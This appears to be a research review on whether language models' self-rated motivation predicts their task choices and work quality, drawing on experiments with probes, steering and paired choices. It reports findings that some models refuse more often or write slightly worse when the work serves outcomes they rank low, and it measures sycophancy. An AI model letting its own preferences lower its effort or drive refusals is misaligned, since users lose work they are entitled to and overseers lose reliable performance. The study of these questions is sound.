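4. The best candidate is motivation, in the behavioural sense of a lasting tendency to take up some tasks and avoid others.

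The experiment supports the first three claims, more firmly for GPT-4o than for Llama. The claim about motivation depends on how well other explanations fit the same data. A model might rate and choose tasks by whether it can or should do them, by how well it expects to do them, or by how appealing people generally find them. In each case, the ratings would still predict choices, but they would reflect something other than the model's motivation.

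### Tasks the model can't or shouldn't do

A model's motivation ratings may match its choices because both reflect what it can or should do. Suppose a prompt tells the model to choose between walking a dog and writing a poem, and then to do the task it chose. Only the poem is possible in writing, so a model that picks it may just be following the instruction. If the model also rated the dog walk at 5 because it has no body, the rating and the choice will seem to show that motivation predicts choice, even though both reflect inability. If the task it rejects is forging a prescription, both might reflect a judgment that it shouldn't do the task.

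The models' explanations suggest that many of the lowest ratings went to the dataset's physical and forbidden tasks. Of the 20 words that Nahum and colleagues found most characteristic of ratings of 20 or below, "capable" ranks first, and the others include "physical", "illegal", "unethical" and "harmful". A very low rating therefore often seems to reflect whether the model can do the task or is allowed to. But models don't always give low ratings to tasks they can't do, since they rated volunteering at an animal shelter highly.

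The 15 category labels together explain 68% of the variance in the ratings. Feasibility can't account for all of that, since the labels also separate coding from creative writing. But only 32% of the variance is left for differences between tasks with the same labels. Most of the random pairs combine different kinds of task, so the ratings could predict choices well overall even if they didn't predict which of two poems a model would rather write.

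The simplest control is to drop the physical and forbidden tasks. If no task is in both categories, 1,066 tasks remain, and about 1,000 of the 1,500 pairs contain only these tasks. That should be enough to test whether the ratings still predict choices.

A stricter control compares tasks within a category, but few of the existing pairs allow this. Given the sizes of the categories, at most about 220 pairs contain two tasks that share one. With so few pairs and a narrower range of ratings, GPT-4o's z would drop from 13.7 to about 3, and Llama's from 6.3 to about 1.4, even if the ratings worked just as well within categories. It would be better to keep every pair and add the categories to the logistic model:

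ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·D + c₁·K₁ + … + c₁₅·K₁₅

K₁ is 1 if only the first task belongs to category 1, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise, and the other Ks work the same way. The slope b measures whether the ratings predict choices beyond what the categories do. If the ratings predicted choices equally well within categories, each model's z would fall by only about 43%, and Llama's would be about 3.5 before any correction for overlapping pairs.

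Nahum and colleagues report neither control, although their published data would allow both. Wang and colleagues came closer in their choice experiment, which drew most of its questions from the 34,405 left after they removed harmful and low-quality ones from 40,000 candidates. The models still had strong preferences. A model would typically choose its favourite type of question over its least favourite 97% of the time. Models therefore prefer some tasks to others even when they can do both and neither is clearly forbidden. But the researchers didn't collect separate ratings, so we don't know whether ratings would have predicted these choices.

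In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on each of two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. The probe is a simple formula that uses a model's internal activity as it processes a task to predict how strongly the model favours that task in choices. They then tested the probe on a whole topic, such as maths or fiction, that they had left out of its training. Its predictions still had a correlation of 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen with the preferences implied by the models' choices, so the probe had learned more than a list of favourite topics. Self-reports could still reflect only favourite topics, because a model could carry this information internally and not use it when it rates a task.

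Dropping every task that a model might refuse could also remove some tasks it is really averse to. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) asked five models for donation advice and found that all five models' refusal patterns correlated with their preferences. On other tasks, the refusal patterns were mixed. It may therefore be hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether it refuses a task because it judges that it shouldn't do it or because it would rather not.

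Letting the model decline both tasks would help test whether inability explains its choices, as long as it could clearly do both. *Social Priors* has a suitable pool of tasks, with 30 creative requests written by people and 30 tedious ones generated from templates. If a model opts out of sorting a list of words, inability is a poor explanation.

When one of the tasks is impossible or forbidden, a model's ratings may predict its choice just by reflecting the model's limits. The link between ratings and choices would still hold, but it could be explained by feasibility instead of motivation. The case for motivation would fail if the link disappeared among tasks the model is both able and allowed to do. Nobody seems to have published that test.

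### Expecting to do well

Ratings and choices could also agree because ratings are forecasts of performance, as the online commenter suggested, and choices depend on the same forecasts. A model may rate debugging at 90 because it expects to do it well, and choose it over a poem for the same reason. Developers train models to give good answers, so a model told to choose one of two tasks might reasonably pick the one it expects to do better.

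The ratings seem to include something like this forecast. Using factor analysis, Nahum and colleagues found two factors behind the five preliminary ratings in the longer version of their prompt. Interest, challenge and value belong mainly to a "want" factor, while mastery and low fear belong mainly to an "able" factor. The overall motivation score rose with both factors, but more strongly with "want".

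The two factors are strongly correlated (0.66), and their correlations with overall motivation are 0.90 for "want" and 0.80 for "able". From these figures, we estimate that "want" alone accounts for 80% of the variance in motivation, "able" alone for 64%, and both together for 88%. How able a model says it is therefore adds only about 8 percentage points to what "want" explains, whereas "want" adds about 24 points to what "able" explains. If the overall score were just a forecast of success, "want" should add almost nothing to "able".

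However, each model wrote all of these numbers in one response, and they may reflect one general impression of the task. Before the researchers rotated the factors to make them easier to interpret, one dimension accounted for 76% of the variance in the five ratings and the next for 15%. People who form a good impression of someone often rate that person highly on every trait, and a model could do something similar with tasks.

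The best response to the performance explanation is that expecting to do well is part of motivation in people. Nahum and colleagues cite a review by the psychologists Jacquelynne Eccles and Allan Wigfield, who are known for the theory that people take up activities they value and expect to do well in. Someone who avoids the piano because she expects to play badly is still less motivated to play. The ratings would be misleading only if they reflected expected performance and nothing else.

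Existing results on choices don't show how much of the link comes from expected success. Wang and colleagues had models choose among 514 questions and estimated the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. Models preferred questions where a very helpful answer was possible, an effect equivalent to winning 76% of the time. This fits the performance explanation. They also avoided questions where an honest answer would probably be unwelcome, an effect equivalent to losing 86% of the time. A model might answer such a question well, so this seems to count against the explanation, unless "doing well" includes pleasing the person who asked. Even a preference for sorting 10 words over 20 could reflect a lower chance of making a mistake. Almost any preference fits the performance explanation unless researchers measure expected success separately.

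Researchers could measure it by asking the model, in a third independent session, how likely it is to do each task well. If E is the difference between the two forecasts, the logistic model becomes:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·D + e·E

If b falls close to zero, the motivation ratings predict choices only because they contain the forecast. If b stays well above zero, the ratings also contain something else that helps predict the choice. The forecast is itself a self-report, so it would be worth repeating the analysis using the measured quality of the model's work instead.

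### A shared idea of which tasks are appealing

The most serious challenge to treating the ratings as self-reports is that models may base both their ratings and their choices on a learned, common stereotype of appealing tasks. A model's rating would then predict its choice, but any other model's rating, or a person's, might predict it just as well.

The study with human participants measured how much the models' ratings resemble such a stereotype. Participants' judgments of what motivates people and of what motivates AI systems together account for 43% of the variance in the ratings, and the two sets of judgments explain different parts of it.

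Nahum and colleagues picked six tasks from each tenth of the rating scale, so the 60 tasks included far more low-rated ones than a random sample would. This widens the spread of ratings, which usually makes correlations like this one larger. They also told participants who judged a typical human to imagine someone able to do the task, but gave no such instruction about the AI system. Participants who thought an AI system would be unmotivated to volunteer at an animal shelter may partly have meant that it can't go there. Their judgments may therefore match the models' ratings partly because both reflect what an AI system can do. This also complicates the choice test.

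Models' choices can follow common human tastes too. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, showed pairs of life stories to GPT-5.4 and to a broadly representative sample of Americans, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A model can do this by always picking the more popular life. If, in each pair, 70% of people prefer the same life, such a model will agree with a random person 70% of the time, while two random people will agree 58% of the time.

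A self-report is useful if it contains information about this particular model's choices that the stereotype doesn't already provide. Resembling people isn't a problem in itself, since even a person with very ordinary tastes has preferences.

### Whose ratings predict the choices best

To find out, researchers can predict one model's choices from another model's ratings. If Llama's ratings predict GPT-4o's choices as well as GPT-4o's own ratings do, then GPT-4o's ratings are probably not telling us anything special about GPT-4o. The logistic model can include both:

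ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·D(own) + c·D(other)

If the model's own ratings contain extra information, b should stay clearly above zero. Nahum and colleagues report no comparisons between one model's choices and another's ratings, but the published data would allow 20, because all five models rated the same tasks and chose from the same pairs.

An average of four other models' ratings could predict Llama's choices better than Llama's own ratings do just because averaging cancels random errors, and Llama's errors are large. A fairer comparison would use one model's ratings at a time and correct for how reliable they are. Researchers could also ask the same model how motivated AI assistants in general would be to do each task. If those ratings predicted its choices as well as its ratings of its own motivation did, asking the model about itself would have added nothing.

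Pairs of tasks on which every model agrees can't test self-knowledge, because every model's ratings will predict the same choice. Wang and colleagues ranked types of question by how much each model preferred them, and the rankings of two models typically correlated at about 0.79. For professional assignments grouped by industry, the correlation was only about 0.5 to 0.6, and a few pairs of models had almost unrelated rankings. Professional assignments would therefore probably make a better test than everyday questions. *do llms have stable preferences*, an online report on twelve tasks, found that GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 liked and disliked the same tasks but sometimes differed a lot in how strongly.

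The same control with human ratings would need new data. Participants judged only 60 tasks, so we would expect about three of the 1,500 random pairs to contain two of them. Researchers could instead have the models choose between the two tasks in each of the 1,770 possible pairs of those 60.

Researchers have run similar controls on other kinds of behaviour and mostly found little sign of self-knowledge. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) had 12 models and model variants predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations. One evaluation measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user pushed back, in each of several academic subjects. Even when the models saw the exact questions, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at only 0.24. Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated with their own behaviour at 0.28, and the average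 of other models' predictions about themselves correlated with it at 0.35.

That average cancels noise, but a more direct comparison gave a similar result. On average, a model's predictions correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour. Newer and more capable models showed no clear improvement. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models describe AI assistants in general, with a bias in their own favour.

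Training doesn't reliably give models an advantage in predicting their own behaviour either. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026), trained models estimated how likely a change to a prompt was to change a model's answer. A stronger Qwen model did this better for Llama than Llama did for itself, although models had an advantage on their own behaviour in one other pairing. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on claims about their own behaviour and about each other's. Each model learned to predict the other as well as the other learned to predict itself.

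*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the other side. Models answered questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained their answers. A second model then used the explanation to predict what the first would say about a similar patient. The first model's own explanation removed 30% to 36% of the second model's errors, depending on the model family. An explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer removed 28% to 33%. Models' own explanations were better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, but the unrelated models' explanations still provided around nine-tenths of the benefit.

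An advantage like this might not come from introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues, in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict that same behaviour. Critics replied that models are generally better at predicting models similar to them, and that every model is most similar to itself. If the critics are right, GPT-4o Mini's ratings might predict GPT-4o's choices better than Llama's ratings do, and GPT-4o's own ratings might predict them slightly better still.

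Shared stereotypes therefore don't refute the link between ratings and choices, but they could change what the link shows. If other models' ratings predicted GPT-4o's choices equally well, a user could still use ratings to guess which task GPT-4o would choose, but couldn't treat GPT-4o's rating as a report about GPT-4o in particular.

Motivation might still differ from the behaviours in these studies. To predict how often it gives in to pushback, a model has to summarise what it does across many conversations, and Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single response contains this information. An attitude to one task, by contrast, could be present as soon as the model reads the task. The probes support this, because they predicted choices better than a baseline that used another model's representation of the same text. When Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play an evil character, its probe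 began to score harmful tasks above harmless ones, while the baseline kept the original order. The probe must therefore have detected more than a fixed association with the task's wording.

Researchers could use the same method to test whether the ratings draw on this information. Gilg and colleagues altered Gemma's internal activity along the direction the probe had found, upwards for one task and downwards for the other. The chance that Gemma chose a given task was about 99% when they favoured that task and about 1% when they favoured the other. If the same change also raised the task's rating in a separate session, the rating and the choice would have a common source inside the model. If the rating stayed the same, ratings and choices may agree only because the model learned similar associations for each.

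## Whether the choice predicts what the model does next

People usually assign a model one task rather than letting it choose between two, and they want to know how well it will perform. A rating that predicts choices would therefore be more useful if it also predicted the quality of the work. We would expect some connection in people, since someone who chooses a crossword over ironing will probably also take more care over the crossword. Language models' ratings correlate with quality across different tasks. But when researchers keep the task the same and change only the incentive, a model's preferences are a poor predictor of how well it will do the work.

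### Ratings and quality across tasks

Nahum and colleagues had each model do all 1,305 tasks in separate sessions. GPT-4o then gave each answer seven scores from 1 to 7, for qualities such as completion, creativity, attention to detail, and effort and engagement. The average of the seven is the answer's overall performance score.

A model's rating before the task correlated with this score at 0.33, averaged across the five models, so the rating accounts for about 11% of the variation in performance. Ratings given after the task correlated at 0.41, but they weren't predictions, because the model's input by then included its own answer. The researchers also treat answer length as a rough sign of effort. Length correlated with the earlier rating at 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in length, and with the later one at 0.30.

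Nahum and colleagues consider the performance correlations comparable to those that psychologists find in people, but the human figures, as with Deci's experiments, typically compare people rather than tasks, and some tasks are easier to do well than others. A model will often give low ratings to the 18% or so of tasks that it can't or shouldn't do, and GPT-4o will probably give a low score to an answer that declines to walk a dog. The imaginary model from earlier rates such tasks around 10 and all others around 85. If its answers to the first group score one point lower on average, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of one point, its ratings and performance will correlate at about 0.34. That is as large as the published correlation, even though this model's ratings don't predict how well it performs on the tasks it can do.

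The 1,000-token limit on answers adds to the problem, because a model that started counting to a billion would have reached it after a few hundred numbers. GPT-4o would then have had to mark the task as unfinished, however diligently the model counted. Of the seven scores, completion had the highest correlation with the earlier rating (0.37), as we would expect if feasibility explained much of the link. The effort score correlated with the rating at 0.31, but GPT-4o barely distinguished effort from completion, since those two scores correlated at 0.83.

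Length is an even weaker measure when the tasks differ, because a list of 20 interview tips takes more text than a translated sentence, whatever the model's attitude to either task.

The published data would allow two better analyses. Researchers could recalculate the correlation without the physical and forbidden tasks. They could also check whether a model does better on the task it picked from each pair than on the one it passed over, which would link choice to performance directly. Both analyses would still compare different tasks, so task difficulty could influence the results.

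### The same task with a reward

The framing experiment removed differences in difficulty by keeping the task the same. Each model did every task without a framing and then again with each framing, including the promise of $1,000. This promise led models to choose the rewarded task most of the time and generally raised their ratings. If ratings and choices reflected something that also drives effort, the rewarded answers should have been better. The table shows how the answers changed.

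| Model | Change in overall performance (1–7) | Change in effort score (1–7) | Change in length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.28 | −0.24 | −50 |
| GPT-4o Mini | −0.09 | −0.08 | −3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.28 | −0.29 | −71 |
| Mistral-v0.3 7B | −0.10 | −0.08 | −12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.09 | +0.09 | +69 |

Overall performance fell slightly in all five models, and each drop was statistically significant. Only Gemini wrote more for the reward and scored higher on effort, but its answers were still worse overall.

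The threat of punishment produced a starker mismatch in Llama. Its ratings and its choices had both favoured the task that carried the threat, so either would have predicted better work. Instead, its performance fell from 5.28 to 3.75, and its answers became about 40% shorter.

GPT-4o's overall score dropped under all eight framings meant to raise motivation. Some of the drop could come from adding odd text to the prompt, since a model that uses part of its answer to respond to a threat may lose points for relevance. Nahum and colleagues accept that raising a model's stated motivation isn't enough to improve its performance consistently.

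The discouraging framings made the work worse, as the researchers intended. However, the futility framing included the statement "there is no point in trying hard", which a model trained to follow instructions could treat as permission to do less. The quality of its work could therefore drop without any loss of motivation.

### Writing for a preferred cause

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a more thorough test on seven newer models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They measured which outcomes in the world each model prefers, then checked whether it writes better when good writing would bring about a preferred outcome.

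To measure the preferences, they had each model make thousands of forced choices between outcomes. Some outcomes were numbers of lives saved, for members of different religions, people of different nationalities, or animals such as giant pandas and cockroaches. Others were political policies, such as a larger child tax credit or a national ban on abortion. The researchers then fitted a Thurstonian model, a relative of the Bradley–Terry model that uses a bell curve instead of the logistic curve:

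P(choose i over j) = Φ((uᵢ − uⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

Here u is the average value, or utility, that the language model's choices imply for an outcome, and σ is how much that value varies. Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given number. If two outcomes have equal utility, the formula gives 50%.

Zhou and Ackerman set aside 5% of the pairs to test the fit. The fitted utilities predicted the choices in those pairs with 94.4% accuracy on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and type of outcome. Some of these choices were easy to predict, because the models almost always preferred saving more members of a group to saving fewer. Still, the choices were far from random.

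The models wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and Chinese-to-English translations. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text won. For each comparison, the model wrote two texts from prompts that differed only in this outcome. One outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third.

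Three other language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview and GPT-5 mini) judged which text was better, without access to the outcomes. They compared each pair in both orders, to counter position bias, and could declare a tie. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons were ties, which Zhou and Ackerman left out of the percentages below.

| First version compared with second | Comparisons won by the first | 95% interval |
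|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome v. dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urged to make a great effort v. not urged | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" v. told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome v. no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcome made no detectable difference. Even the top of its interval, 53.6%, corresponds to odds of only 1.16 to 1, while urging the model to make an effort gave odds of 3.3 to 1. When Zhou and Ackerman looked at the 28 combinations of model and task separately, urging produced a significant improvement in 25 of them, and a preferred outcome did not produce one in any.

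The length of the texts is consistent with the judges' verdicts. When Zhou and Ackerman urged the models to try harder, incident reports grew by 66 words on average and essays by 17. When they changed only the outcome, from a dispreferred one to a preferred one, incident reports grew by 1.6 words and essays by 0.3.

The success of urging the models to try harder shows that they could write better and that the judges could tell. But urging is an instruction, and instruct models are trained extensively to follow instructions, so its success doesn't show that the models have a motivation that the preferred outcomes failed to engage.

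### Whether the incentive was too weak

The models may have shown no effect because they were already doing their best. To test this, Zhou and Ackerman compared texts written for preferred outcomes with texts from the standard prompt in the effort experiment, in which a win would fund care at a children's hospital. The texts for preferred outcomes won 48.6% of these comparisons (interval 45.7% to 51.4%). Urging had easily improved on the same prompt, so the models could have written better texts for the outcomes they preferred but didn't.

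Another possibility is that the models didn't care enough about the outcomes. If so, the preferred side should win more often as the gap in utility grows. Each extra unit of utility multiplied that side's odds of winning by 1.03, which isn't significantly different from 1. However, the 95% interval extends to 1.14. At that value, a win rate of 50% at the smallest gap (0.31 units) would rise to about 63% at the largest (4.23 units), so this check doesn't rule out a modest effect of very strong preferences.

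The preferred side did best, at 57.3%, in the 10% of comparisons with the largest gaps. Ackerman has since traced that result to the political policies, where models seem to have written worse texts when a win would fund a policy they ranked low. The result for harmful outcomes was similar. Zhou and Ackerman chose those outcomes because developers had probably trained the models to avoid them. Models may therefore do worse work for an outcome they strongly reject, even if they don't do better work for one they favour.

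The main experiment wasn't well suited to testing this. In three of its four types of outcome, even the less preferred outcome saved a life, such as a cockroach's, so those comparisons were between a large benefit and a small one. The worse work for harmful causes might also reflect a mild form of refusal, learned in training for certain topics, rather than a preference.

Zhou and Ackerman also let the models reason before writing their essays, but this made no difference. They found no reliable advantage on other kinds of task either. On a set of programming problems, for example, the models solved 57.7% for a preferred outcome, 59.5% for a dispreferred one, and 57.3% with no outcome.

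Readers of the study have also objected that a model might realise that no sponsor exists and ignore the promised outcome. Ackerman replies that harmful outcomes changed the models' writing in the same kind of prompt, and that when the models wrote out their reasoning, they took the scenario at face value far more often than they doubted it. The second point is weaker than the first, because a model can doubt a scenario without writing that down. But the first isn't conclusive either, since a harmful topic might discourage a model even if it doesn't believe the sponsor exists.

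Another reader suggested that later training may have removed a link between preference and quality that existed in the text the models first learned from. People often write better when they care about the result, but developers train models to answer well whatever the subject. Testing this would require models without the later training, and Ackerman knows of no paired-choice experiments that used them. There is also no comparison with people, so we don't know whether they would write a noticeably better essay to save 1,000 strangers than to save one.

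### Matching the question to the behaviour

Nahum and colleagues' choice test, which one reader cited as evidence against Zhou and Ackerman's conclusion, measures something different from Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition. The choice test varies the task and records which one the model picks, while the competition keeps the task the same and varies what would follow from doing it well. A model could reliably pick the vacation itinerary over the counting and still work to its usual standard on whichever task a user assigned. The designs do overlap in the answers that Nahum and colleagues' models wrote for a promised $1,000, and there the results agree.

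Psychologists wouldn't expect one measure to predict both kinds of behaviour. In 1977, Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued that an attitude predicts an act well only when both concern the same action, target, context and time. For example, a person's attitude to swimming on Tuesday morning is a better guide to whether she will go than her opinion of exercise in general.

By this principle, the number a model gives for planning a vacation is a good match for choosing to plan it, because both concern taking up the same task. It is a worse match for the quality of the plan. A preference for saving pandas over cockroaches is a worse match still for the quality of an essay on an unrelated topic. (It also lacks the forecast of success that a task rating may contain.)

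Even given this principle, Zhou and Ackerman's result isn't trivial, because people do work harder for outcomes they care about, even when the work is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Someone who hates ironing may iron with great care for a sick friend. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that forced choices between outcomes don't uncover desires of this kind, and that seemingly misaligned preferences are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. Their evidence supports the first claim for writing quality in the models they tested. The second claim needs more support, because a model that plans its own work constantly chooses between options, and a preference can affect those choices without affecting effort.

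In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the matching principle on 11 models. They compared a general personality questionnaire with questions about a specific behaviour, such as whether the model intended to flip cards carefully in a card game with risky draws. In people, broad personality traits rarely correlate with specific behaviour above 0.20, while the intention to do something specific correlates with doing it at about 0.47.

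The contrast was similar when the questions and the behaviour were in the same conversation. The specific questions correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average across three tasks, which measured risk-taking, honesty about confidence, and sycophancy (giving in to other people's opinions). On the same tasks, the best correlations for the personality questionnaire were only about 0.06 to 0.07. The correlations for the specific questions also differed greatly between models. Claude 4.5 Haiku's self-reports correlated with its behaviour at 0.75, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correlated at −0.53, so it tended to do the opposite of what it had reported.

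In separate sessions, self-reports still predicted honesty but no longer predicted sycophancy. Kocielnik and colleagues found that sycophancy itself wasn't consistent from one session to the next, which probably explains the result. Even a well-matched question can't predict behaviour that changes with the conversation. The study measured correlations across different settings of the same model, such as its temperature and system prompt, which is a harder test than predicting choices between very different tasks.

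The conflicts that Gu and colleagues found between stated and revealed preferences are less surprising in this light, because their study compared a general principle with one specific case. Nottingham, in *Lit review stated vs revealed preferences*, also objects to treating some of these choices as bias. A model that has to write either "she" or "he" for a nurse can't express neutrality, even if it accepts the principle. A closer match would be to ask the model which pronoun it would use for this nurse and then see which one it writes.

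Two sets of choices can disagree even when they are closely matched. Abels and colleagues used each model's answers to separate questions to estimate what it values, then used the estimates to predict its decisions in the last round of a game. They chose the last round because a player has no later moves to plan for, so planning ahead can't explain a mismatch. The predictions still differed from how the models played, most consistently in how much money the model earned for itself.

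### Advice, refusals and accuracy

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, by Katarina Slama and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, compares several kinds of behaviour using the same preferences. The researchers had five unnamed models choose between pairs of possible donation recipients. There were 72 recipients, and each model saw all 2,556 pairs five times. Each model also ranked 36 of the recipients directly, and the correlation between this ranking and the one from its choices was 0.91 or 0.92 for each model.

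These preferences closely predicted the models' donation advice. When a user asked which of two recipients to support, the rankings implied by the models' advice correlated with their own preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When a user asked how to divide $100,000 among the 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. The pairwise question was very similar to the one used to measure the preferences, and the prompt acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. The models also refused more often when a less-preferred recipient was involved, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

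The effect on accuracy was much weaker. The models answered 9,427 yes-or-no questions about short texts, after a prompt saying that correct answers would help the user win money for one of the recipients. Two models were significantly more accurate for recipients they preferred, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. In a smaller set of 3,270 questions, one model was significantly less accurate for recipients it preferred. The other two showed no significant relationship.

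That model's accuracy rose only from 88.9% for its least preferred recipients to 89.5% for its most preferred, so a user would get about one more correct answer in every 170 questions. The correlation could still reach 0.64 because Slama and colleagues averaged over thousands of questions for each recipient, which removes so much noise that even a tiny difference can put the recipients in a consistent order.

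The researchers then gave the models harder tasks, which required several steps and tools such as web search. Here they compared only each model's five most and five least preferred recipients, and found no significant differences. They caution that the experiment was too small to detect a slight effect.

They offer two explanations for the weak results. Training models to be helpful may suppress any influence of preferences on the quality of an answer, or the preferences may be shallow associations, strong enough to affect how a model orders a list but not how it does a task. If helpfulness training is the reason, preferences could have more influence when it is unclear what being helpful requires. The donation advice is consistent with this, since the user's request had no correct answer.

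### Tests on newer models

Developers have started to test their own models' task preferences. According to *do llms have stable preferences*, Anthropic turned choices between tasks into Elo scores in its system card for Claude 4, which describes how it tested the models. Elo scores come from chess, where the difference between two players' scores predicts how often one will beat the other. Opting out has a score of zero, as in *Social Priors*.

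Scores like these could replace the ratings in the tests above. Researchers could compare them with self-reports from independent sessions, and then with graded work on the same tasks. Comparing a model's work on a task it likes with its work on one it dislikes would again confuse preference with difficulty, but comparing two models with different preferences could help. If one model prefers writing poems and the other prefers debugging, researchers can test whether each has a relative advantage on the task it prefers. Any difference in difficulty between the two tasks affects both models, so it largely cancels out. Differences in skill could still explain the result, since a model may prefer the task it is better at.

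Changing a preference inside a single model, as Gilg and colleagues did with Gemma, would avoid that too. Researchers could alter Gemma's internal activity in the same way while it does an assigned task, and have judges grade the result without knowing which change Gemma received. They would also need to test random changes of the same size, because such changes can make a model's writing worse for reasons unrelated to preference. If quality rose when the change favoured the task and fell when it opposed it, the preference behind the choice would also affect the work. If quality stayed the same, Gemma's choices would predict which task it takes up but not how well it does it.
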